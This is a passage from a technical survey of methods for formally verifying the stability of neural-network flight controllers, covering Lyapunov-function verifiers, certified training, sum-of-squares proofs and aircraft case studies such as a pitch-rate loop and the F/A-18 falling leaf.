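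"Falsified" means that the program has found a state where the condition fails. This rules out V but does not show that the aircraft is unstable. For instance, the loop x⁺ = −0.5x converges to zero from every starting state. Yet if V(x) is x for positive states and −3x for negative ones, V rises from 1 to 1.5 when the state moves from 1 to −0.5. The engineer needs a better V, and the failing state shows where to improve it.

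"Unknown" means that the verifier ran out of time or memory before it could prove or disprove the condition. The condition may hold by a margin too small for the bounds computed so far to confirm, or it may fail at a state that the search missed. A verifier is complete if it would always settle the question given unlimited time. Because every run has a limit, even a complete verifier can return "unknown", and that result is not a proof that the condition holds.

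### SMT solvers and mixed-integer programming

One of several older methods for the same problem uses an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, which decides whether any values satisfy a logical formula, here one about real numbers. To prove that V decreases, an engineer uses the solver to search for a counterexample, a state in B with V(x) < ρ where V falls too slowly or the next state leaves B. If the solver shows that no such state exists, the condition holds.

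The solver dReal can handle sines, exponentials and other nonlinear functions because it works with a tolerance δ. If it returns "unsat", no counterexample exists, so the Lyapunov conditions hold throughout the region. If it returns "δ-sat", this means only that some state would be a counterexample if the inequalities were loosened by up to δ, so that state may not be a real counterexample.

False alarms are unavoidable near the equilibrium, because the decrease there is smaller than δ. In the example, the state halves at each step, so V(x) = |x| falls by 0.5|x|. With δ = 0.001, the engineer must exclude all states within 0.002 of zero. V(x) = x² falls by only 0.75x², so the excluded radius grows to 0.037. A quadratic V can therefore leave a much larger hole at the same tolerance. FOSSIL and LyZNet both rely on dReal, and Yarbrough and colleagues attribute the size of FOSSIL's hole to dReal's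 tolerance.

Mixed-integer programming gives each neuron that can switch a variable a, equal to 1 if the neuron is active and 0 if it is not. For h = ReLU(z) with z between ℓ and u, the constraints are

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ ua, h ≤ z − ℓ(1 − a).

Setting a = 1 forces h = z, and setting a = 0 forces h = 0. A solver then minimizes F subject to these constraints. On [1, 9], the example needs one such variable, for h₂. With a = 0, x is at most 5/3 and the minimum of F is 0.5. With a = 1, the minimum is 0.1. The solver returns the smaller value, 0.1, which is the exact minimum over the region.

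If a could take any value between 0 and 1, the constraints would reduce to the same straight-line upper bound that bound propagation uses. The mixed-integer solver must also set each switch to 0 or 1, and n switching neurons have up to 2ⁿ combinations. The standard encoding also requires the aircraft's equations to be piecewise linear, so any sines and cosines need piecewise linear approximations first.

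Li and colleagues argue that both approaches scale poorly because they make little use of graphics processors. They are promoting their own verifier, but competition results are consistent with their argument. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* reports that the best-performing tools again combined linear bounds with branch and bound on graphics processors. However, the methods now overlap. α,β-CROWN uses mixed-integer programming on some smaller networks, and NeuralSAT, which borrows its search method from SMT solvers, came fourth in the main track.

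### Hyperlyve and the exact pieces of V

If V is a ReLU network, it is linear on each of finitely many pieces of the state space. The tool Hyperlyve lists all these pieces and checks each one. Its first version handled only networks with a single hidden layer, and Yarbrough and colleagues have extended it to deeper networks.

The program starts inside one piece and finds the flat faces that bound it. Crossing a face switches at least one neuron on or off, which gives the constraints of a neighboring piece. The program then solves a small optimization problem to check whether that piece has any interior. It repeats this until it has found every piece that the network's first layer creates, then subdivides each one by the neurons of the next layer. Different processors can subdivide different pieces without exchanging information.

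V is linear on each final piece, so its lowest value on that piece is at a corner. To prove that V is positive, the program only has to evaluate it at every corner except the equilibrium. The equilibrium must itself be a corner, because otherwise V could not have its minimum there. Hyperlyve's training procedure builds this requirement into the network.

Checking that V decreases is also simpler on a single piece, because the gradient of V is constant there and only the equations of motion remain nonlinear. Hyperlyve bounds them with the same kind of linear relaxation as α,β-CROWN and splits the piece if necessary. Whole-box verifiers must bound V and the equations of motion together, which makes the bounds looser. Listing the pieces can still take exponentially long in the worst case.

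Yarbrough and colleagues gave finished, valid Lyapunov functions to three verifiers with a limit of one hour each. Hyperlyve ran on a 64-core processor. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck, the top two tools in the 2026 competition, had a graphics processor as well. Times are in seconds:

| System | States | Neural controller | α,β-CROWN | Vibecheck | Hyperlyve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 2 | yes | 14.7 | 6.9 | 6.5 |
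| Lorenz equations | 3 | no | 32.7 | 8.4 | 11.7 |
| Two-link robot arm | 4 | yes | over 1 hour | over 1 hour | 143.2 |
| Epidemic model | 5 | no | 139.7 | over 1 hour | 3.2 |
| Epidemic model | 7 to 10 | no | over 1 hour | over 1 hour | 3.2–3.3 |

Hyperlyve has a large lead on the bigger systems, but its developers chose the tests, and every V in them is a ReLU network of the kind the tool was built for. The ten-state result is weak evidence about flight control because the epidemic model has no controller. The largest system with a neural controller is the robot arm, whose V had about 3,000 pieces. The check covered joint angles within 22.5° of the equilibrium. Finding and checking a valid V for the arm took 3,194 seconds in total.

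A nearly correct V can also be hard to reject. Late in training for the arm, one candidate failed on a single piece. Hyperlyve found the failure in 13 seconds, α,β-CROWN took 53 minutes, and Vibecheck ran out of time.

Hyperlyve's stability theorem applies to aircraft only if the closed loop's equations are continuously differentiable, meaning that they have no kinks. The controllers in its experiments meet this condition because they use the smooth function tanh. ReLU controllers and actuators with hard limits do not, so the theorem does not cover even the two-neuron example.

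The other restriction concerns the region that the proof covers. *Hyperlyve* claims asymptotic stability throughout the chosen box, but its tests check only that V is positive and decreasing there, not that trajectories stay inside. One of its own test systems shows the gap:

ẋ₁ = −x₁ + x₁x₂, ẋ₂ = −x₂, with both states between −10 and 10.

A trajectory that starts at the corner (10, 10) leaves the box at once, and x₁ climbs to about 8,100 before the trajectory returns. Other researchers had already proved that this system converges from every starting state, but the check inside the box cannot show that, because a system that diverged outside the box could pass the same tests. Apart from the tiny hole, the tests support convergence from the largest sublevel set of V that fits inside the box.

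### The quadrotor benchmark

The planar quadrotor in LSNC-ReLU, a VNN-COMP 2026 benchmark, is closer to flight control than any of Hyperlyve's test systems. It has six inputs, one for each state variable. The learned model of the quadrotor's motion uses only ReLU, so the problem has no sines or cosines and mixed-integer methods can also handle it.

The benchmark contains 80 instances, each requiring a proof over one randomly chosen ring of states. The time limits total 0.6 hours, an average of 27 seconds per instance. The network has 275 parameters, compared with 138 million in the competition's largest image classifier. It is also unusually easy to verify for its size because the α,β-CROWN team, which proposed the benchmark, trained the controller and V with verification in mind.

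A tool scores 10 points for each correct proof or valid counterexample, nothing for "unknown" or a timeout, and loses 150 points for a wrong answer. Across the 24 benchmarks of the main track, which include LSNC-ReLU, the leading tools settled most of the 3,373 instances:

| Tool | Proofs | Counterexamples | Total settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,982 | 1,182 | 3,164 |
| Vibecheck | 1,947 | 1,161 | 3,108 |
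| PyRAT | 1,586 | 1,093 | 2,679 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,639 | 998 | 2,637 |

Most of these benchmarks concern image classifiers and other networks outside any control loop, so the totals measure the tools' general strength more than their ability to prove stability. Even a perfect score on LSNC-ReLU would not by itself certify the quadrotor's controller, because the rings are random and may leave gaps. A trajectory could pass from a proven ring into a gap where nobody has shown that V decreases. For a guarantee, an engineer would have to verify one continuous range of V, from the edge of a small hole around the equilibrium out to the boundary of the claimed region.

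## Training a controller that can be verified

Two networks that issue the same commands can differ in how hard they are to verify. Adding two neurons to the two-neuron controller from the one-state example, both computing ReLU(x − 5) and with output weights K and −K, does not change its commands, because their contributions cancel at every state. But linear bound propagation bounds each neuron separately between two lines, and the lower line for one does not cancel the upper line for the other. With K = 1, the best lower bound that one pass can give for the fall in |x| over [1, 9] drops from 0.1 to −1.7. Splitting the interval at x = 5 restores the proof, but a larger network could contain hundreds of near-cancellations, many needing their own splits.

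If training rewards only good flying, the loss does not depend on K, so training does not push K toward zero. It also does not produce a Lyapunov function V, so an engineer would have to find one afterward that is both valid and simple enough to verify using the bounds. Researchers therefore often train the controller π and V together.

### Conditions built into the networks

Some of the Lyapunov conditions need no training. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, write V as

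V(x) = |φ(x) − φ(0)| + ‖(εI + RᵀR)x‖₁,

with the equilibrium at zero. Here φ is a neural network, R is a trainable matrix, ε is a small positive number and ‖·‖₁ is the sum of absolute values. The first term is never negative and the second is positive whenever x is not zero, so V is zero at the equilibrium and positive elsewhere, whatever weights the training produces. For their quadrotors, they use a quadratic V, xᵀ(εI + RᵀR)x, which meets the same conditions.

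They treat the controller similarly. They subtract the network's output at the equilibrium and add the trim command, so the controller always outputs the trim command there. Omitting this step can invalidate the stability certificate. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of the controllers released with an earlier method, one of which commanded 0.37 at a point where equilibrium requires zero. The system could not rest at that point, so no certificate of convergence to it could be valid.

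Training has to enforce the remaining conditions, that V decreases and that the next state stays in the box. If the loss only penalizes violations, training can minimize it by making V so large that almost no state satisfies V(x) < ρ, which leaves a region too small to be useful. The loss therefore also needs a term that rewards a large region. Yang and colleagues pick states that they want the region to include and penalize any with V above ρ.

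### The counterexample loop

The most common training method is counterexample-guided inductive synthesis, or CEGIS:

1. Train π and V on the states collected so far.
2. Search the box for states that violate the Lyapunov condition.
3. Add those states to the training data.
4. Repeat until the search finds no more violations, then run a verifier over the whole box.

Suppose the controller in the one-state example is u = −clip(kx, −1, 1), with V(x) = |x|, and V must decrease by at least 1% per step throughout the box from −9 to 9. If training has reached k = 2.5, the controller overcorrects near zero and turns x into −1.4x. A search that starts at 0.1 and moves toward larger violations stops at 0.4, where the next state is −0.56. Training on that one state lowers k to 2.09, and the condition then holds throughout the box.

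In this example, the search can also miss violations. With k = 2.5, they occur only where |x| is below about 0.48, which is about 5% of the box. Elsewhere the penalty is zero, so a search that starts there has no slope to follow. If the violating states covered 5% of the range of each of six variables, they would fill only one part in 64 million of the box. A second weakness is that training stops as soon as the violation disappears, which leaves no margin. At k = 2.09, near zero, |x| shrinks by exactly the required 1%, so any looseness in a verifier's bounds would block the proof.

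In early versions of the loop, a full solver searched for counterexamples. Chang, Roohi and Gao's *Neural Lyapunov Control* (2019) used an SMT solver, and Dai and colleagues' *Lyapunov-stable neural-network control* (2021) used mixed-integer programming. Yang and colleagues (2024), who include Hongkai Dai from the 2021 paper, write that the SMT method produced only simple controllers and struggled beyond two state variables. They write that the mixed-integer method scaled better but needed a piecewise linear approximation of the plant.

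Yang and colleagues replaced the solver with a gradient search on a graphics processor and ran the verifier only after training. They also added a penalty on the size of the weights, which would shrink the useless pair of neurons in the opening example. For the quadrotor, they had to exempt states with V(x) ≥ ρ from the decrease condition, because the search always found a violation when they required V to decrease throughout the box.

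Yang and colleagues' hardest case was a planar quadrotor that holds its height using a lidar, a laser sensor that measures distances to the ground along six rays. The controller never receives the true state, so a second network, called an observer, estimates it from the lidar readings. The proof covers eight variables, four for the true state and four for the errors in the estimate. They describe their work as the first formally verified neural control of this kind. The proof allows for a wrong initial estimate but not for sensor noise.

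They also found an error in earlier work. Wu and colleagues (2023) had reported a verified controller for a planar vertical-takeoff aircraft with six state variables. The verifier worked correctly, but the code applied it to the wrong region. The code was meant to skip only a small hole around the equilibrium, where all six variables are below 0.1, which is a millionth of the box. Instead it skipped every state in which any one of them was below 0.1, which is nearly half of the box. After Wu and colleagues corrected the code, training no longer succeeded.

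### Certified training

*Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2024) adds the verifier's bounds to the loss. Its method, CT-BaB, divides the box into smaller boxes and computes an upper bound on how much any state in each one violates the condition. A positive bound adds to the loss, even if no state in that small box violates the condition. The bound is computed by multiplying and adding the weights, so training can follow its gradient.

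In the opening example, the bound is 0.3 − 2K when K is above 0.1. Reducing K improves the bound without changing any command, so certified training shrinks the pair of neurons. Once K is below 0.15, a single pass proves the condition on [1, 9].

A bound over the whole box would be too loose to guide training, so CT-BaB divides it into smaller boxes. After each pass through the data, it splits every box whose bound is still positive, along the variable that gives the lowest loss. For the planar quadrotor, the number of boxes grew from 46,336 to 29 million. The loss also includes a lightly weighted term for counterexamples that a gradient search finds.

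By the end of training, the bounds proved the condition on 95.6% of the boxes. α,β-CROWN then settled the rest, examining 154 million boxes in all. It can start from the boxes left over from training instead of splitting the region again, which cut the verification time from 144 seconds to 49. For the lidar quadrotor, verification from scratch had not finished after 12 hours, but starting from the leftover boxes it took 0.8 hours.

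Shi and colleagues report that their planar quadrotor controller, trained with CT-BaB, was 80 times faster to verify than Yang and colleagues' controller, trained with the counterexample loop. The tutorial by Li and colleagues gives a factor of only 5 for a planar quadrotor, possibly from an earlier version of the experiment. Neither figure includes training, which took 1.5 hours with CT-BaB and 8 minutes with the counterexample loop. Training and verification together took slightly longer with CT-BaB, 1.51 hours compared with 1.24 hours. On the lidar quadrotor, CT-BaB was faster overall, taking 2.8 hours compared with 9 hours.

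### Growing the region from simulated flights

Both methods fix the box before training, which limits the region they can find. The 2025 method of Li and colleagues enlarges the box as it trains, using a theorem by the Russian mathematician Vladimir Zubov. The theorem describes a function W that is zero at the equilibrium and approaches 1 at the edge of the region of attraction. One way to construct it is to add up the state's distance from equilibrium over the whole future trajectory:

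W(x) = tanh(a ∫₀^∞ ‖x(t)‖ᵖ dt),

where x(t) is the trajectory starting at x, and a and p are positive constants. The function tanh squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1.

In the one-state example, the corresponding total is the sum of |x| over all steps. With a = 0.005, it gives:

| Starting state | Sum of \|x\| | W |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 24 | 0.12 |
| 9 | 153 | 0.64 |
| 9.9 | 385 | 0.96 |
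| 10 | infinite | 1 |

W reaches 1 exactly where the region of attraction ends. An ordinary Lyapunov function need not reveal that boundary.

Training pushes V toward W. Simulating every trajectory until it converged would be slow, so the method simulates a short stretch, as little as 0.01 seconds, and uses the network's current estimate for the rest. It draws training states from both inside the estimated region and far outside it. Random sampling would rarely pick states inside the region, which ended up filling less than 1% of the box even for a cart-pole, a cart that balances a pole.

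The program periodically simulates trajectories from the current region and expands the box to include every state on the trajectories that converge. A counterexample loop then removes the remaining violations. In cart-pole tests without this loop, the controllers passed the simulation test in every run but never passed the formal check, so a controller can perform well in simulation without a valid certificate.

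Most of the largest regions from this method are unproven. Li and colleagues formally verified the two-variable systems and the cart-pole. For the six-variable systems, they searched for counterexamples and found none, but the products in V̇ made the bounds too loose for a proof. They proved in 58 hours that one sublevel set of the planar quadrotor's V is forward invariant, which does not prove convergence.

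In simulations of a three-dimensional quadrotor with 12 state variables, over a million trajectories all converged. But longer searches often still found states that violated the Lyapunov condition, so the Lyapunov function does not certify stability.

### Verified regions and times

Each cell below gives the region's volume and the verification time. The volumes are products of distances, angles and speeds, so they can be compared only within a row.

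| System | State variables | Wu and colleagues | Yang and colleagues | Shi and colleagues | Li and colleagues, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 2 | 53; 11 s | 239; 33 s | 505; 1.8 s | 2,947; 3.6 s |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 0.037; 2.2 min | – | 1.35; 2.7 s | 306; 21 h |
| Planar vertical-takeoff aircraft | 6 | – | – | 47; 16 s | 19,100; no proof |
| Planar quadrotor | 6 | – | 3.3; 1.1 h | 54; 49 s | 6.6 million; no proof |
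| Planar quadrotor with lidar | 8 | – | 6.7 × 10⁻⁹; 8.9 h | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶; 0.8 h | – |
| Three-dimensional quadrotor | 12 | – | – | – | 1.2 billion; no proof |

The times for Wu and colleagues' controllers come from later runs with α,β-CROWN. The volumes in the last column are averages over five training runs.

Large volume ratios are less impressive in many dimensions because the stretches in each direction multiply. CT-BaB's region for the lidar quadrotor has 164 times the volume of the earlier one, which in eight dimensions is an average stretch of 1.9 times in each direction. For the planar quadrotor, a ratio of 16 means a stretch of about 1.6 times.

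The controllers are small. Yang and colleagues' quadrotor networks have two hidden layers of eight neurons each, and Shi and colleagues kept that design. Training can also fail to produce a verified controller. Li and colleagues ran CT-BaB five times on the cart-pole with different random starts, and it succeeded only once.

The flying systems are simple too. The planar quadrotor moves only up, down and sideways and tilts in one plane. Its equations are

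ẍ = −(u₁ + u₂) sin θ / m, ÿ = (u₁ + u₂) cos θ / m − g, θ̈ = l(u₁ − u₂)/I,

where x and y are the horizontal and vertical positions, θ is the tilt, u₁ and u₂ are the rotor thrusts, m is the mass, g is gravity, l is the arm length and I is the resistance to rotation. There is no drag or wind, and the rotors respond instantly. In Shi and colleagues' version, each rotor can produce 1.25 times the craft's weight, while hovering takes only half the weight from each.

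The three-dimensional model adds more axes of rotation but still omits aerodynamic drag. A ducted fan model in Li and colleagues' tests includes drag, but so little that drag alone would take over a minute to halve the craft's speed.

These models are reasonable for slow flight near a hover but less convincing at the edges of the larger boxes. Li and colleagues' final box for the planar quadrotor includes rotation rates of up to 88.8 radians per second, or about 14 turns a second. The missing aerodynamics would matter at that speed.

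None of the systems in these papers is a fixed-wing aircraft. A wing's lift and drag depend on its airspeed and its angle to the airflow, and the wing can stall. A proof for the quadrotor equations doesn't cover these effects.

### Whether verifiability costs performance

In principle, training a controller for easy verification does not have to make it fly worse. In the one-state example, the controller u = −clip(1.1x, −1, 1) brings any small deviation to zero in a single step, the fastest possible, and V(x) = |x| certifies it as easily as it certifies slower controllers.

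But a controller can meet the Lyapunov condition and still correct deviations slowly. With u = −clip(0.11x, −1, 1), a deviation shrinks by 1% per step and takes 69 steps to halve. This controller still passes a check that requires a 1% decrease for |x| < 9. A penalty on large weights, like the one Yang and colleagues use, would favor it over the fast controller. The loss would need a separate term for speed or tracking accuracy to prevent that.

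The published results don't show how much flight performance a controller loses when it is trained to be verifiable. Yang, Shi, Li and their colleagues compare the size of the verified region and the time needed to verify it. They don't compare tracking error, control effort or settling time with those of a network trained only to fly well. On a planar quadrotor, Yang and colleagues' controller has a larger verified region than a standard linear controller with the same thrust limits. That is a safety advantage, but it doesn't show which controller holds a hover more precisely.

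### Whether the proof covers the original controller

Joint training changes the controller's weights, so the proof applies to a different closed loop from the one the engineers may have started with. This does no harm if they fly the retrained controller and test its performance again. It is an obstacle in the case Song and colleagues consider, where the regulator cannot change the controller.

The regulator can keep the controller's weights fixed and train only V. The counterexample loop and certified bounds still work, but training can no longer remove neurons that make verification harder or correct the controller's behavior in states from which the aircraft diverges.

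Another way is to prove that the original controller stays close to a certified one. The difference between two networks is itself a network, so a verifier can bound it. Suppose the original's command always stays within 0.05 of the command from the two-neuron controller in the one-state example. The difference then acts like a small gust, and from every start with |x| < 9.5, the deviation shrinks to about 0.1 or less, though it may never reach zero. If the two controllers disagree by 1 or more, the proof for the certified one gives no useful guarantee for the original.

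Any later update to the weights also needs a new proof or a new bound on how much the updated controller differs from the verified one. For Shi and colleagues' planar quadrotor, repeating the verification would take about a minute if the new controller were as easy to check, but ordinary retraining for performance could make the controller harder to verify.

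## Algebraic proofs and the case of an aircraft pitch-rate loop

The verifiers described so far take a proposed V and bound it box by box. Algebraic methods instead describe the network by inequalities that relate its inputs to its outputs. An optimization program then searches for V and the proof at the same time. The controller's weights stay fixed during the search, so these methods suit a controller that cannot be retrained.

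### Bounding the controller between two lines

In the one-state example, let w = clip(0.6x, −1, 1) be the controller's correction, so that x⁺ = 1.1x − w. Near zero, w is 0.6x. Farther out, w stays at ±1, so the ratio w/x falls as |x| grows, reaching 1/9 at |x| = 9. For every state with |x| ≤ 9, w therefore lies between x/9 and 0.6x. Each step multiplies x by 1.1 − w/x, a factor between 0.5 and about 0.989, so x converges to zero.

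Control engineers call the wedge between the two lines a sector. A single inequality describes it:

(w − x/9)(0.6x − w) ≥ 0.

This is a quadratic constraint, because its terms are squares and products of x and w. To prove that V(x) = x² decreases, a program looks for a way to write the drop in V as a multiple of the constraint plus some squares. One answer is

x² − (x⁺)² = 4.5(w − x/9)(0.6x − w) + 3.5(w − x/7)² + (13/700)x².

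The first term cannot be negative while |x| ≤ 9, and the squares are never negative, so V falls by nearly 2% or more at each step in that range. Anyone can check the identity by multiplying out the brackets, without trusting the program that found it.

### From one neuron to many

Yin, Seiler and Arcak applied this idea to whole networks in *Stability Analysis Using Quadratic Constraints for Systems With Neural Network Controllers* (2022). Suppose the plant is linear, x⁺ = Ax + Bu. Let zᵢ be the input of neuron i and hᵢ its output, both measured from their values at equilibrium, and let hᵢ lie between αᵢzᵢ and βᵢzᵢ. With V(x) = xᵀPx, the program looks for a positive definite matrix P and multipliers λᵢ ≥ 0 such that

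(x⁺)ᵀPx⁺ − xᵀPx + Σᵢ λᵢ(hᵢ − αᵢzᵢ)(βᵢzᵢ − hᵢ) < 0

whenever x and h are not both zero. Wherever the sector bounds hold, the sum is at least zero, so V must fall.

The command u and the inputs zᵢ are weighted sums of x and h. The left side is therefore a quadratic form, and the inequality holds exactly when the form's matrix is negative definite, meaning that all its eigenvalues are negative. For the one-state example, with P = 1 and a multiplier of 4.5, the matrix is

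[−0.09, 0.5; 0.5, −3.5].

The entries of the first matrix inequality depend linearly on P and the multipliers, so the search for them is a convex problem that standard solvers handle efficiently. A second matrix inequality keeps the certified ellipsoid inside the region where the sector bounds are valid.

The method is conservative because the proof has to cover every function that fits the sectors, including functions the network never computes. The example above used one sector for the whole clip. Suppose we instead give each of its two neurons its own sector. When |x| ≤ 9, the first neuron adds between x/9 and 0.6x to the correction, and the second subtracts between zero and about 0.49x. The constraints then allow the smallest addition with the largest subtraction, which would give w = −0.38x and make x grow by 48% in a step.

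No real state produces that combination. For positive x the first neuron always adds the full 0.6x, and for negative x the second one subtracts nothing. The separate sectors don't capture this, so they can prove convergence from |x| < 2.86 at best, while the single sector works for any bound below 10. Constraints that link the neurons can recover some of the lost range. A quadratic V also limits the certified region to an ellipsoid, and a nonlinear plant needs its own sector bounds.

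### Describing a ReLU exactly

Polynomial constraints can describe a ReLU with no slack at all. For h = ReLU(z), they are

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h(h − z) = 0.

The equation forces h to equal either 0 or z, and the two inequalities leave only the larger of the two. Unlike the mixed-integer encoding, this one needs no on-off variables.

A proof can use the equation freely because it adds nothing to either side. For instance, a ReLU's output is never larger in size than its input, because

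z² − h² = (z − h)² − 2h(h − z),

where the last term is zero and the other is a square.

Larger proofs have the same form. A polynomial is a sum of squares (SOS) if it equals a sum of squared polynomials, in which case it can never be negative. Every such polynomial has the form mᵀQm, where m is a list of products of the variables and Q is a matrix with no negative eigenvalues. Finding a suitable Q is a semidefinite program, a standard kind of convex optimization. To prove that V decreases in a region, the program looks for an identity

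V(x) − V(x⁺) − ‖x‖² = s₀ + Σᵢ sᵢgᵢ + Σⱼ pⱼeⱼ.

Each gᵢ is an expression that the constraints keep at or above zero, such as h − z for a neuron or c − ‖x‖² for a region around the equilibrium. Each eⱼ is an expression that equals zero, such as h(h − z) or the difference between x⁺ and the plant's formula for it. The sᵢ are sums of squares and the pⱼ are arbitrary polynomials. The coefficients of V, sᵢ and pⱼ enter linearly, so the program can solve for them together.

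The identity ensures that V falls by at least ‖x‖² right up to the equilibrium, so in exact arithmetic the proof has no gap there, unlike the box-by-box checks. The search can fail even for a stable loop, because the chosen polynomials may have too low a degree or the left side may be nonnegative without being a sum of squares.

### A search that succeeds on an unstable system

Detailleur, Ducard and Onder (2025), in *Improved Sum-of-Squares Stability Verification of Neural-Network-Based Controllers*, show that a decreasing V is not enough. Their example is x⁺ = 2x, which diverges from every state except zero. On the region |x| ≤ 0.5, the search accepts

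V(x) = (x² − 4)²/5.

When the state moves from 0.1 to 0.2, V falls from 3.184 to 3.136. V decreases as the state moves away from the equilibrium because V has a maximum there, not a minimum.

A second optimization detects the error by searching for a level γ such that the set V(x) ≤ γ contains the equilibrium and fits inside the region. Here V is 3.2 at zero, so γ must be at least 3.2, but the set then includes states out to ±2.83 and no longer fits. Most earlier researchers avoided the problem by using only functions known to have their minimum at the equilibrium, usually xᵀPx.

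In their later paper, Detailleur and colleagues construct a much larger family of functions with their minimum at the equilibrium. V may depend on the neurons' outputs as well as the state, so it can bend where the network does. They also introduce smooth functions that polynomials can describe exactly, to replace two common neuron functions, tanh and softplus. One of them is cx/√(1 + c²x²), which levels off at −1 and 1 as tanh does. Training a network with these functions avoids the loose bounds that tanh would need.

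Another improvement enlarges the certified region. The program starts with a small ellipsoid derived from the linearized loop, then alternates between enlarging the region with its shape fixed and changing the shape with some of the multipliers fixed. Each region contains the previous one and has its own proof.

The test case was an unstable plant with two states and a limited actuator. No controller can recover the plant once the magnitude of its second state reaches 2. The researchers trained a network with ten hidden neurons to imitate model predictive control, which plans ahead by solving an optimization problem at every step. Two more neurons represent the actuator limit. The algorithm stopped after seven rounds. The certified region was smaller than the set of states where the model predictive controller has a solution, but it included some states outside that set.

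These programs work in floating-point arithmetic, so the identities hold only approximately. The same paper prints the coefficients of a Lyapunov function for a mass on a spring, and they include linear terms of about 10⁻⁷ that should be zero. As printed, V is negative at some states less than a billionth of a unit from the equilibrium. Such a defect hardly matters in practice and can often be removed, but a strict proof requires rounding the coefficients to exact fractions and checking the identity again.

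### The pitch-rate loop

Wahby and colleagues applied this method to a small hybrid aircraft that takes off vertically and cruises on a wing. Their model of its pitching motion is

Jq̇ = Mδ − Dq, τδ̇ = δ_c − δ.

Here q is the pitch rate, δ is the deflection of the elevons (the control surfaces on the wing), and δ_c is the commanded deflection. J is the aircraft's resistance to rotation, M is the pitching moment per unit of deflection, and D is aerodynamic damping. The elevons follow their command with a time constant τ of 0.05 seconds.

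The control law is incremental nonlinear dynamic inversion (INDI). A conventional inversion law computes the whole deflection from an aerodynamic model. INDI estimates what the aircraft is already doing and computes only the change it needs:

1. It multiplies the pitch-rate error by 20 per second to get a desired angular acceleration.
2. It subtracts an estimate of the current angular acceleration.
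3. It multiplies the difference by J to get the extra moment required.
4. It adds an estimate of the moment that the elevons already produce, and divides by M to get the desired deflection.

The elevons can move only 40° either way. Wahby and colleagues express this limit with two ReLUs, as in the one-state example.

The estimates in steps 2 and 4 come from filters, which have memory. The closed loop therefore has five state variables: the pitch rate, the pitch acceleration and three filter values. Filters connected to ReLUs form a recurrent equilibrium network, a broad class that includes ordinary feedforward networks and networks with memory. Detailleur and colleagues had already extended the sum-of-squares method to this class.

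Wahby and colleagues searched for V among polynomials of degree four. They enlarged the search region until the solver could no longer find a valid V, then computed the largest level set of V inside it. They plot a two-dimensional slice of this certified region in scaled coordinates, with the three filter values at zero. The region crosses both elevon limits, so it includes states where the commanded deflection exceeds what the elevons can deliver. Linear stability analysis ignores the limits and gives no guarantee for those states.

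Based on the published parameters, the elevons on that slice reach their limit at a pitch rate of roughly 5.2 radians per second, or 300° per second, so the certificate covers some states beyond that rate. In the model, however, damping alone cuts the pitch rate by 63% every 6.4 milliseconds. With the elevons centered, the nose would turn less than 2° before the rotation stopped. Because the modeled aircraft recovers without control input, the proof is useful mainly for ruling out a destabilizing controller.

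### What the pitch-rate certificate leaves out

The controller is a conventional law that engineers designed by hand, and its only two neurons represent the elevon limits. The study shows that the method can certify an aircraft control loop written as a network, but not that it can certify a trained network with hundreds of neurons controlling the same aircraft.

The aircraft model is also linear and describes small deviations from level flight at 20 m/s. It has no variables for airspeed or angle of attack, so it cannot represent a stall. It also doesn't cover hovering or the transition to forward flight. Because the model omits pitch angle, the certificate shows only that the aircraft stops rotating, which it could do with its nose pointing in any direction.

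The proof assumes a commanded pitch rate of zero, no gusts, and a controller that has exact values for the aircraft's inertia and elevon effectiveness. The last assumption matters because INDI's main attraction is that it tolerates errors in such values. Wahby and colleagues plan to extend the method to mismatched values and to the aircraft's full nonlinear rotation.

The conversion to discrete time leaves a further gap. The study uses steps of 0.01 seconds and assumes that each rate of change stays constant during a step, but the pitch rate decays too quickly for that assumption to be accurate. With the elevons centered, the differential equation reduces a pitch rate of 1 to 0.21 after one step, while the discrete model takes it to −0.57. The certificate applies to the discrete model, and the study does not bound the difference between that model and the differential equation. The solver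 uses a numerical tolerance of 10⁻⁹, and the study reports no exact recheck of its result.

### The F/A-18 falling leaf

Earlier researchers analyzed a conventional controller on a far more nonlinear aircraft problem. The US Navy lost several F/A-18 Hornets to the falling leaf, a motion in which the aircraft drops out of control while rolling and yawing from side to side. According to *Susceptibility of F/A-18 Flight Control Laws to the Falling Leaf Mode*, by Chakraborty, Seiler and Balas, engineers did not detect the problem when validating the original control law. The Navy and Boeing later redesigned the part of the law that handles roll and yaw, and the new version suppressed the motion in flight tests with aggressive maneuvers.

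The same researchers' *Applications of Linear and Nonlinear Robustness Analysis Techniques* compares the two laws. Linear analysis showed only a marginal improvement from the redesign, while estimates of the region of attraction showed a substantial one. The two results are compatible because linear analysis describes only small deviations from trim, and the falling leaf happens far from it. Random simulations can also miss nonlinear effects of this kind, and *Nonlinear Trajectory-Based Region of Attraction Estimation for Aircraft Dynamics Analysis* (2021) cites the falling leaf as a well-known example.

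A sum-of-squares proof shows that a whole set of states is inside the region of attraction, while a single simulated flight that diverges shows that its starting state is outside. The true boundary lies between the proven set and the starting states that diverge. If that gap is wide, engineers need a better V or more simulations.

Sum-of-squares methods need polynomial equations, but engineers usually store aerodynamic data in tables. They must first fit polynomials to the data, and the proof then holds only for the fitted model. Chakraborty, Seiler and Balas fitted a polynomial model to the pitching motion of NASA's Generic Transport Model, a research aircraft, and estimated regions of attraction around its trim conditions.

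The F/A-18 study covers nonlinear flight without a neural network, while the pitch-rate study represents ReLUs exactly but uses a linear aircraft model. A proof for a neural controller near stall would have to combine the two, which would greatly increase the number of variables. The pitch-rate proof already has 16, because the five states, two neurons and one command each appear at both the current step and the next. A general sum of squares of degree four needs a matrix with 153 rows for 16 variables and 20,301 rows for 200. Wahby and colleagues note that sum-of-squares methods have handled loops with hundreds of states, neurons and inputs combined, but proofs of that size would presumably have to use a lower degree or leave out most of the terms.

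### Controllers that are stable by construction

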